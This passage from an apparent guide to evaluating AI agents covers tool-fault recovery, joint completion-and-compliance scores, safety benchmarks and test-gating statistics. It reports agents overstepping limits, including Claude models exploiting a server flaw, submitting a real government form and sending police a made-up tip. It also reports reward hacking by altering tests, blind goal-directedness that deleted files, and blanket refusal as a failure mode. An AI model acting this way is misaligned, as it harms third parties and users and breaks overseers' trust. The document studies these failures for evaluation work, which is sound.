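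Larger models do not necessarily recover much better. Across six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 more points of success in the clean condition but only five more points of recovery. Those models come from several developers and differ in more than size. Chen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from size within the Qwen3 family. On the 473 retail tasks, the loss was 46.7 points for the smallest model and 14.0 for the largest.

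### Scoring an agent that stops

In 100 of the tasks, the agent has only one route to the goal. If a tool on that route fails permanently, Zhu and colleagues count the run as a success only if the agent stops. Without a warning, none of the nine models stopped correctly in more than 9% of runs. The table compares these results with those for the same tasks when the fault was temporary and a retry would work. Both columns cover explicit errors, and the arrows show the effect of the warning.

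| Model | Stopped correctly after a permanent fault | Completed the task after a temporary fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% → 21% | 36% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5% → 39% | 74% → 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9% → 60% | 67% → 79% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3% → 16% | 47% → 65% |

The instructions partly explain the low scores without a warning. The standard prompt told the agent to complete every part of the task and skip none, and said nothing about stopping. The warning told it to stop and report the problem if no tool could complete a required step. The standard prompt therefore tests whether an agent will stop on its own despite being told to complete everything, while the version with the warning also tests whether it follows an instruction to stop. Even with that instruction, Sonnet 4.6 continued or otherwise failed in 79% of runs.

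An agent also fails if it recognises the permanent fault but still calls a later tool that depended on the failed step. In the lamp shop, an agent would rightly fail for emailing the customer to confirm a refund it never issued. A tester would have to decide separately whether the agent may send an apology for the delay, since an apology does not depend on the refund.

Chen and colleagues did not reward stopping during training because they feared that agents would learn to give up too soon. In the results above, the warning improved both stopping and successful retries. But other instructions could improve stopping while reducing successful retries, and an overall success rate might not show this. If 10% of a test's runs have no solution, an agent that never stops can still score 90%.

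A tester can check whether an agent stops only when it should by reporting how often it stops when no route exists and how often it stops when one does. An agent that always gives up would score 100% on both, and one that never does would score 0% on both. The tester should also read what the agent reports when it stops, because an agent that gives up on a refund but tells the customer the money is on its way has not stopped properly.

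## Finishing the task within limits

In the seventh stage, the constraint test, a manager must approve any refund above $50. Testers score completion and compliance separately, so each run has one of four outcomes.

| | Stayed within the limit | Broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Gets approval, then refunds $84 | Refunds $84 without asking |
| Did not finish | Asks for approval but never issues the refund | Refunds $84 on the wrong order without asking |

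The completion rate covers the top row and the compliance rate covers the left column. The shop can't work out from these two rates how often the agent does the job properly. Suppose an agent finishes 60% of its tasks and stays within the limits on 60%. It does 60% of the tasks properly if these are the same runs, but only 20% if they overlap as little as possible. In general, for a completion rate c and a compliance rate s, the share of runs that achieve both lies between max(0, c + s − 1) and min(c, s), so a tester has to count those runs directly.

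The joint score can't replace the separate scores, though, because an agent that stops to ask a question gets the same zero as one that pays the wrong customer.

### Completion under policy

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, proposed an early joint score called completion under policy. If Cₜ is 1 when the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of rules it breaks along the way, then over T tasks

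completion under policy = (1/T) Σ Cₜ × [Vₜ = 0]

The bracketed term is 1 if the agent broke no rules and 0 otherwise, so a single violation cancels the credit for that task.

The revised benchmark has 375 tasks in three web applications, including a shop's back office, and 3,057 rules that apply to those tasks. Some rules require the agent to ask before deleting a record, while others bar it from certain pages or from inventing data. If rules conflict, the organisation's rules outrank the user's preferences, which outrank the task's instructions. For example, if company policy requires private code repositories, the agent should create a private one even when the user asks for a public one.

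Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all based on GPT-4o, now an old model. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Share of completions that kept every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without violating a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. WebVoyager looks the most compliant, but Levy and colleagues say this is because it was a weak agent that seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply.

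The scores are also lenient because they are pass@3, which requires only one success in three attempts. When all three attempts had to succeed within the rules (pass^k applied to the joint score), the best agent scored 5%.

More rules made compliance harder. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while completion regardless of policy hardly changed. The hardest tasks average more than 18 rules, so small error rates on each rule add up, as they do over the checkpoints of a long task.

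The benchmark does not test how an agent responds to a refusal, because its simulated user approves every request automatically. In the lamp shop, an agent could pass even if it messaged the manager and then issued the refund without reading the reply.

### Unwritten limits and impossible tasks

Many limits on ordinary work are not written in any policy. Suppose the notes on order 4817 mention the customer's illness. No rule requires the agent to leave this out of an email to the courier, but any careful employee would. Other limits leave no acceptable way to finish the task.

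| Limit | In the lamp shop | Correct result | What the tester has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A manager must approve refunds above $50 | $84, after approval | When approval came and when the agent paid |
| Ordinary care | The order notes mention an illness | $84, with nothing about the illness in any email | What the agent wrote, and to whom |
| Rule that blocks the task | The manager refuses approval | No refund, and an accurate report | That no money moved, and what the agent reported |

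If the manager refuses the refund, an agent that behaves perfectly still gets zero on the usual joint score, because no refund was issued. Such tasks need their own success check, as do tasks where tools are blocked.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, a study from the University of California, Riverside, Microsoft and NVIDIA, tested mostly unwritten limits. They define "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their 90 desktop tasks, built on OSWorld, fall into three equal groups:

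- The request is harmless but the context is not. A user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, and the file also contains private notes.
- The request leaves something out. A user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts, and agents that guessed from the names often deleted all the files.
- The request contradicts itself or is impossible. A user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, or to set aside 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk.

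Some agents responded to the disk request by running system commands that left the virtual machine unable to start. If they had stopped instead, the task would have been unfinished, but the computer would still have worked.

### Setting out to break a limit, and succeeding

A model judged whether the agent in each run showed blind goal-directedness in its reasoning or actions, and whether it fully carried out the undesired action. On average across nine models from 2024 and 2025, the first happened in 80.8% of runs and the second in 41.3%. The table shows five of the models.

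| Model | Showed the tendency | Carried out the action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |

Llama-3.2-11B had the safest outcomes of the nine models. But it attempted the wrong thing more often than most of the others and lacked the skill to finish. A tester who recorded only the damage would approve this model, though a more capable version might succeed in causing harm.

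The judge agreed with people on 93.75% of verdicts in a check of 48 runs. All 48 runs came from GPT-4.1, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the judge evaluates other models.

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in tests of ten models on 492 risky tasks. The newest models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o judged the agents' intentions, while programs checked what had happened on the computer. The agents showed a risky intention in 84.9% of runs and completed the risky action in 59.6%.

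Some harm was accidental. Agents often tried to close an advertisement but clicked slightly off target and opened it instead. More accurate clicking would fix this, but it would not improve the safety of an agent that opens the advertisement on purpose.

The paper's totals conflict with its claim that 64.59% of runs with a risky intention ended without the completed action. It reports a risky intention in 84.9% of runs and a completed action in 59.6%, so at least 44.5% of runs must have had both. That means at most 48% of the runs with a risky intention can have ended without the action. The error would have been visible in a table of all four combinations of intention and action.

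Neither study estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues mostly kept tasks that had often triggered a risk in trial runs, and Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks until these reliably brought out the behaviour. All the models tested are now old.

Warning agents in their instructions to consider safety and feasibility, and to reflect before each step, reduced blind goal-directedness. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. But with a similar warning, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command anyway. The researchers tried the warnings on the same 90 tasks, where caution is nearly always right, so the results don't show whether the agents also became reluctant to do harmless work.

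### Limits inside everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) builds limits into 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. The agents work through files, commands and application interfaces, with no screen. A typical task comes with 188 files, some of them out of date or contradictory. In one task, the agent replies to a clinic about an appointment. It can use a private calendar entry to choose a time, but mentioning that entry in the reply breaks a limit.

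Ninety of the tasks have lists of yes-or-no criteria, with a total of 340 for correctness and 381 for safety. The other ten have programmed tests. The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, so there were 53,100 runs in total.

| | Met every safety criterion | Failed at least one |
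|---|---|---|
| Met every correctness criterion | 23,552 (44.4%) | 2,589 (4.9%) |
| Failed at least one | 21,197 (39.9%) | 5,751 (10.8%) |

Another 11 runs had no clear verdict. In total, 15.7% of runs failed a safety criterion. Among runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion, so if a user had checked only correctness, about one in ten of the results they accepted would have been unsafe.

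Incorrect runs failed on safety about twice as often, at 21%. Part of the reason is that the two kinds of criteria overlap. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires the plan to keep a child's school pickup covered. Of 531 answers, 422 failed it, and an answer that never mentions the pickup counts as a failure. By the researchers' reading, an answer can fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group just by leaving something out. Other criteria are more clearly about harm. In a task about freight charges, 40% of answers recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

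ShellBench also fails an agent on safety if it leaves no files, which happened in 711 runs. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent that does nothing breaks few or no rules, so compliance rates from the two benchmarks measure different things.

The table gives results for seven of the models. Since every criterion must pass, the first column is a joint score.

| Model | Correct and safe | Failed on safety, all runs | Failed on safety, correct runs |
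|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 20.6% | 7.9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is less than four points behind GPT-6 Astra on the joint score but failed on safety more than twice as often. Part of the gap comes from two harnesses in which Gemini 4 Carbon left no files in about 13% of runs. Excluding runs that left no files, its safety failure rate is 15.8%, against 9.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Overall, the choice of harness accounted for only 4.7% of the variation in safety between configurations, while the choice of model accounted for 75.5%.

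The standard for a "correct" answer is strict. In a task about choosing a restaurant, 522 of 531 answers gave the right one, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files they were based on. The 9.9% figure therefore leaves out many runs that would have satisfied a user, and safety failures could be more or less common in those runs.

### How far people checked the judge

GPT-6.1 Sol graded attempts at the 90 tasks that had criteria, including its own attempts. To check its grading, annotators graded 290 individual decisions without seeing its verdicts. Of these decisions, 278 had a majority label or only one label, and the model's verdicts matched 89.9% of those labels.

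It was less accurate when it reported a safety failure. People confirmed 81 of its 84 safety passes but only 10 of its 17 safety failures. With so few failures, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of them that were correct is wide, from about 36% to 78%.

This doesn't necessarily make the overall rate too high. Individual safety criteria passed 94% of the time, so even a small share of wrong passes means many missed violations. If the rates in the sample held throughout, about 3.5% of all safety verdicts would be correctly reported failures (0.06 × 10/17) and another 3.4% would be failures the judge missed (0.94 × 3/84). The true failure rate would then be about 7%, close to the reported 6%. But the judge would have found only half of the failures, so its verdicts would be better evidence about averages than about any particular run.

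Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole submissions. When the judge repeatedly graded the same 40 submissions, six got both a pass and a fail.

### Passing the check without doing the work

Some violations raise the completion score. An agent told to fix a program might copy in the expected answers or change the test so that it always passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that cheating can make an evaluation overstate what a model can do.

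In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a cheating test with 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

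The gap between the top and the bottom is too wide to be explained by scoring details. The small rates still matter because agents meet such opportunities many times a day, as Gray Swan argues, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. With 20 independent opportunities a day, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat at least once on 15% of days, and one that cheats 4.1% of the time would do so on 57% of days.

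How often a model cheats depends heavily on the scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, with a cheating rate of 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next model was at 39%. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 was sixth with 4.1%. Buyers can compare models within either test, but neither percentage is a reliable forecast for their own office.

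Gray Swan separately tests whether agents resist hostile instructions that an attacker has hidden in material they read. The separate test is needed because Gemini 4 Carbon was among the best models at resisting these attacks, which succeeded against it in 2.5% of cases, but did poorly on ShellBench's ordinary limits.

### When evaluations reached real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases involved written rules, ordinary care and blocked tasks.

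| What happened | Limit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page | Written rule |
| While doing example tasks on random web pages, Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a made-up sighting related to a homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms | Ordinary care |
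| An unreleased model lost access to the practice copy of a government form and submitted the real one | Blocked task |
| A university's analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the server to run the calculation | Blocked task |

In the last case, the model completed its calculation, so a checker that read only the answer could have passed the run. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing records of its evaluations. Haiku 4.5's repeated submissions show that intention and outcome both matter. An evaluator who considered only intentions might well excuse a model that expected a confirmation page, but the forms had still gone through.

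Anthropic described the consequences as "minimal real-world impact" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). The Philadelphia police had filtered out the false tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations and moved some of them to offline copies. Constraint tests especially need a sandbox because the tester expects some agents to break the limit.

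### What an average hides

Gray Swan's 4.1% is an average over 25 scenarios, so it could describe a model that cheats about once in 25 attempts at every scenario, or one that cheats nearly every time in one scenario and almost never in the rest. A company whose work resembles that one scenario should avoid the second model, but most other companies could use it safely.

Averages also count minor and serious violations equally. Suppose one agent forgets to record the manager's name in 20 of 1,000 refunds, and another deletes the customer database during one of 1,000. Their violation rates are 2% and 0.1%, so the second agent looks 20 times better. Completion under policy has the same weakness, because a task with any violation counts as one failed task. ShellBench's verdict is also only safe or unsafe, which the paper lists as a limitation.

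Weighting violations by the harm they cause would help, but someone has to choose the weights, and enough low-stakes successes can still outweigh one disaster. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, scores each incident separately instead of averaging them. The scores reflect how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to avoid detection. This keeps the serious cases visible, but a list of incidents can't show how often they happen.

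Rare violations are hard to find. If an agent breaks a limit with probability p in each run, the probability of no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest violation rate consistent with n clean runs at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate of one violation in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. The Japanese news site ITmedia reports in *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* that Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour.

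### The agent that refuses everything

An agent that declines every request is useless, but it never skips an approval or leaks a private note. It would score 0% on both measures in the blind goal-directedness study, the best possible result. Levy and colleagues designed completion under policy partly to avoid rewarding such agents, so it gives no credit for unfinished tasks. This means it also gives no credit to an agent that is right to leave a task unfinished.

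Three invented agents show the difference on a test with 80 tasks that they can finish within the limits and 20 that they can't.

| Agent | Finished within the limits (of 80) | Stopped correctly (of 20) | Runs that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Never refuses | 76 | 0 | 24 |
| Usually stops when it should | 72 | 18 | 4 |

The first agent has the fewest violations, and the second completes the most tasks within the limits. A shop would want the third agent, even though it ranks first on neither measure.

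Testers can spot blanket refusal more easily by pairing each risky task with a harmless one that looks almost the same. In one version of the agenda task, the file contains private notes, and the agent should remove them or ask before sending it. In the other, the file contains only the agenda, and the agent should send it without asking.

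## When a later stage is worth running

Every later stage adds runs, so a tester may want an agent to do well in one stage before starting the next. To enforce this, the tester sets a gate, a rule that an agent or a task must meet before the next stage begins. The lamp shop might require an agent to get 80% of ordinary refunds right before anyone tests it with pop-ups. The argument for gates has four premises:

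1. An agent that rarely succeeds in the clean condition has few successes to lose, so disturbing it reveals little.
2. Later stages are expensive.
3. Nobody will deploy an agent that can't finish its tasks, so its behaviour under harsher conditions doesn't matter yet.
4. An agent that has passed a stage will go on passing it, so the tester can move on.

Low scores and high costs are good reasons to delay some tests. The premises about deployment and about lasting passes are much weaker.

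### Low scores leave little room to fall

BENCH2ROBUST, Amazon's test of how agents cope with tool faults, includes 114 telecom tasks. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on these tasks, with and without tool faults.

| Model | Solved without faults | Solved with faults | Tasks lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 22 | 2 | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 19 | 5 | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29 | 24 | 5 | 83% |
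| Qwen3-235B | 42 | 29 | 13 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44 | 34 | 10 | 77% |
| GLM-4.7 | 102 | 78 | 24 | 76% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 104 | 81 | 23 | 78% |

A small drop in success rate under faults is weak evidence of robustness when a model solves few tasks without them. With faults, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell only from 21.1% to 19.3%, while GLM-4.7's fell from 89.5% to 68.4%, which was still more than three times Qwen3-4B's rate without faults. On the 473 retail tasks, where both models started at about 72%, Qwen3-4B lost 47 percentage points and GLM-4.7 lost 29.

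Comparing the share kept removes most of this distortion. Qwen3-4B still keeps the most, at 92%, but if it had lost three more tasks it would have kept 79%, about the same as the others. The researchers estimate the noise on sets of this size at 5–7 points, or six to eight telecom tasks.

These figures suggest a rough minimum for the clean score. If the noise is 7 points, a tester who wants to detect a disturbance that removes a quarter of an agent's successes needs a clean success rate of at least 28%, because a quarter of 28 is 7. The premise therefore supports a gate at around 30% in a test like this one, well short of mastery. More tasks or runs would lower the minimum.

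A higher gate can exclude agents that would do well in a later stage. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five coding agents on 90 programming tasks, once from a clean start and once from work that another agent had submitted as complete. That work still failed some hidden tests, but the new agent was not told this.

| Agent | Clean start | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
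| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Qwen-3.8-Flash had the lowest clean score and the smallest drop, as the premise predicts. But its score of 51% could have dropped much further. Kimi-K2.8-Preview started only slightly higher and fell to 13%. A gate at 55% would have excluded the agent that came second with inherited work. On 90 tasks, chance could change the order of close scores, but it is unlikely to explain why Qwen-3.8-Flash was 18 points behind GLM-5.3-Flash from a clean start and 15 points ahead with inherited work.

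A clean start doesn't test whether an agent will question the work it inherits. When agents were given earlier work, none threw it away and started again. In 59–88% of failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same hidden tests failed at the end as at the beginning, even though the agents could pass most of those tests from a clean start.

A low score can also result from flaws in the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. The checker had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After researchers fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A gate at 50% would have wrongly kept it from the next stage. Before applying a gate, a tester should read some of the failed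 runs, especially on tasks that a leading model never solves.

### What waiting saves

Testing an agent under disturbances would be wasteful if it fails nearly every task in the clean condition. Running a benchmark five times in the clean condition and five times under each of four disturbances takes 25 passes. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks and cost about $72 per task with Claude Opus 4.8, so 25 passes would cost about $194,000. The tester also has to build each disturbance and check that the tasks remain solvable.

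But waiting to run a later stage can also waste work. If the shop's harness discards error messages, the agent can't respond properly to a timeout, however good its instructions are, and a developer who doesn't know this could spend a month improving the instructions. Anthropic recommends starting with 20–50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small test can detect. The same reasoning supports an early trial of each disturbance on a few tasks the agent usually solves. Ten refunds are too few to measure a five-point drop in the success rate, but enough to show that the agent fails almost every time a tool times out.

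Testers can also save money by choosing tasks carefully. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways to select a fifth of a benchmark's tasks. One method, which uses a language model to pick tasks, found more failures than random selection on all ten benchmarks. A set chosen to contain many failures is useful for finding faults, but it will make the agent's overall success rate look too low, so random selection is safer for estimating that rate.

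### Agents that can't finish can still do harm

People deploy agents that often fail if someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer can review each change. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

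An agent can also do harm before anyone deploys it, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it sent a false tip to a police website during a test. In the lamp shop, an agent that completes only 10% of refunds might pay the wrong customer in many of the other runs. In the customer service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules. A tester who waits for an agent to become capable may therefore miss the period when it breaks rules most often.

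Constraint tests should therefore start at once, in a sandbox. However, a weak agent may never get far enough to break a constraint. Suppose it reaches the refund form in only eight of 100 runs and never skips the manager's approval. That result is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 31% among runs that reach the form, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. If all 100 runs had reached it, the upper bound would be about 3%. A violation by a weak agent is a reason to fix something now, but a clean record means little, so the tester has to repeat the constraint tests once the agent improves.

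*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes putting control checks first. A platform must pass checks on matters such as authorisation, human approval and record-keeping before anyone compares its capabilities. No capability score can make up for a failed check, and the agent may take no irreversible actions outside its task.

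This order is sensible for a bank, but the paper doesn't test it. The proposal draws on the bank's comparison of ten platforms, which scored only capabilities, based on vendors' demonstrations. The scores for nine supposedly different abilities were closely correlated, which the researchers attribute partly to how impressive each demonstration was.

### A passed stage can fail again

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) studies a data-analysis agent whose developers test it repeatedly as its models, prompts, tools and surrounding software change. Any such change can make the agent fail a test it passed before. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that edits to prompts, memory or the code around tools can cause accidental failures even when nobody retrains the model. The shop's own software can also change, such as when an update moves the refund button.

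Replacing the model also changes which tasks the agent can solve. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) compares pairs of runs on programming tasks, drawn from a collection of results from different models. On average, 21% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. A list of tasks that qualified with the old model is therefore a poor guide to which tasks will qualify with the new one.

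An agent can pass a gate one day and fail it the next, even if nothing changes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that repeated runs sometimes disagreed about whether an agent cleared a minimum hurdle, much more often on some tasks than on others. If a gate requires 80 successes on 100 tasks, and the agent has the same chance of success on each, an agent with a true success rate of 76% would pass about one time in five, and one with a rate of 84% would fail about one time in nine. Repeating the clean tasks reduces these errors, so a tester has to begin the second stage before they can judge the first.

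### Capability tests and regression tests

Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. A capability test measures what an agent can do well, using tasks it still struggles with, so its pass rate should start low. A regression test checks whether the agent can still do what it did before, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. When an agent passes nearly all the tasks in a capability test, developers can move those tasks to a regression test, which they run after every change to the agent or its model.

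In the lamp shop, ordinary refunds begin as a capability test. Once the agent nearly always gets them right, they become a regression test, and refunds with pop-ups or timeouts become the new capability test. The developer keeps running the clean tasks while working on later stages, because a change that improves results in one stage can worsen them in another. An agent trained to reread the policy page before every click might handle a revised limit well but run out of steps on an ordinary refund.

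A regression test can also detect small drops more easily than a capability test. If an agent has the same chance of success on each of 100 tasks, the standard deviation of its score is about 1 point if that chance is 99% and about 5 points if it is 60%. A five-point drop would therefore stand out in the regression test but could easily be chance in the capability test.

High scores in the clean condition are a reason to run a later stage, because they no longer show much about which agent is better. According to Anthropic, the coding company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer work. A later stage can also separate agents whose clean scores are well below 100%. On the 473 retail tasks in BENCH2ROBUST, the seven models scored within seven points of each other without faults, but with faults the best and worst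 were 36 points apart.

### Three places to put a gate

A tester can apply a gate to the whole agent, apply it to each task, or do without one.

| | Gate on the whole agent | Gate on each task | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Start the next stage if the agent solves 80% of clean tasks | Disturb only the tasks the agent has solved | Disturb every task |
| Saving | All later runs of an agent that fails | Later runs of unsolved tasks | None |
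| What the results cover | All tasks, for agents that passed | Tasks each agent could already do | All tasks, for all agents |
| Main weakness | Can exclude an agent that does part of the work well | Exaggerates the drop and gives each agent different tasks | Spends many runs on tasks the agent rarely solves |

A gate on an agent's overall success rate treats all failures alike. An agent that always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks would fail an 80% gate, but the shop could safely use it for those 60 kinds of order and send the rest to a person. It would therefore be worth testing the agent on those 60 tasks in the later stages.

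A gate on each task would keep those 60, but the tester has to decide what counts as solving a task. *Evaluating More with Less* counts a task as solved if at least half the runs succeed. In one of its benchmarks, about a third of agent-task pairs had both successful and failed runs, so a stricter rule could have changed whether many of them counted as solved.

RETRACE, which tests whether an agent can return to an earlier state, uses a task gate, because Bang and colleagues kept only successful runs they could replay reliably. On OSWorld, about 70–73% of the candidate cases from four of the models passed this check, but only 18% of those from UI-TARS-1.5-7B did. After further filtering, the mix of tasks differed greatly between models.

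| Program | All eligible OSWorld tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | EvoCUA-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 7% | 4% | 25% | 0% |
| Spreadsheets | 15% | 27% | 0% | 18% |
| Presentations | 15% | 29% | 13% | 38% |

A difference in recovery between two models could therefore come partly from the programs they had to use. A model's mistakes are best studied in its own runs, but to rank models, a tester needs tasks that all of them can do. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, measures the share of an agent's clean successes that it keeps under a disturbance. It warns readers to consider this share together with the overall success rate, because each agent's clean successes form a different set.

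### How selection creates a drop

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of another 50. A tester runs every task once and keeps the ones the agent solves, on average 45 of the easier tasks and 15 of the harder ones. On these 60 tasks, the agent's score is 100%, because the tester has removed all the failures. If the agent attempts the same 60 tasks again with nothing disturbed, its expected number of successes is

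45 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.3 = 45

which is 75% of the 60 tasks. A tester who added a harmless pop-up to the second run would see the score fall from 100% to 75% and might blame the pop-up.

The fall happens because some of the successes were lucky. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i, then

expected score on a clean rerun = average of pᵢ² / average of pᵢ

In the example, this is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A stricter gate lets in fewer lucky successes.

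| Gate | Tasks kept, on average | Expected score on a clean rerun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% |
| Solved in one run | 60 | 75% |
| Solved in both of two runs | 45 | 84% |
| Solved in all of three runs | 38 | 88% |
| Solved in all of five runs | 30 | 90% |

Even the strictest gate leaves a ten-point fall, because the agent fails the easier tasks one time in ten. It also leaves the tester only 30 tasks.

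RETRACE largely avoids this error because the remaining actions after a recovery attempt come from the recording, so the agent cannot choose worse ones.

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured how large the effect can be for a simulated robot arm. They ran each attempt at a hammer task twice from the same starting scene, with no intervention either time. Of the attempts that succeeded the first time, 36.8% failed the second time, and 43.2% of those that first failed then succeeded.

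The system being tested takes over briefly when the robot seems stuck. With it, 63.5% of the failed attempts succeeded when rerun, but about two-thirds of those successes would be expected from a plain rerun. On a task with a QR code, the system appeared to rescue 40.7% of failures, but a plain rerun rescued 43.3%. Rerunning only failures can therefore make a useless remedy look good, just as rerunning only successes can make a harmless disturbance look bad. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows a similar error that arises when developers try several versions of an agent and report the best score from the same test.

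In *SWE-Residual*, three agents failed 63–79% of the time with inherited work on programming tasks they had each solved from a clean start. Li and colleagues didn't report a second clean attempt at those tasks, so some of these failures probably come from ordinary variation. *SWE-Residual* also reports drops of 21–54 points across all 90 tasks. These are better evidence that inherited work does harm, because they don't depend on which tasks each agent had solved.

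### Fresh control runs

The remedy is to rerun the selected tasks without the disturbance and compare the disturbed runs with these new control runs. Suppose a pop-up removes a fifth of the agent's successes. On the 60 selected tasks, the agent would score 75% in the control runs and 60% with the pop-up, a loss of 15 points. Without the control runs, the tester would compare 60% with 100% and report a loss of 40 points.

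Control runs work best when done over the same period as the disturbed runs. When Sheng and colleagues ran the same 324 attempts with identical code in eleven rounds, the robot's success rate without intervention varied by 14.5 points, more than chance would explain. If all the control runs happen in one week and all the disturbed runs in another, a shift like this could look like an effect of the disturbance.

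*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested two agents on 56 tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times with disturbances and three times without, for 672 runs in total. Success was lower with disturbances in all six comparisons, and in five of them the confidence interval excluded zero. Because the results were consistent across repeats, the drop is unlikely to be due to one lucky set of runs without disturbances.

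### A budget for 100 tasks

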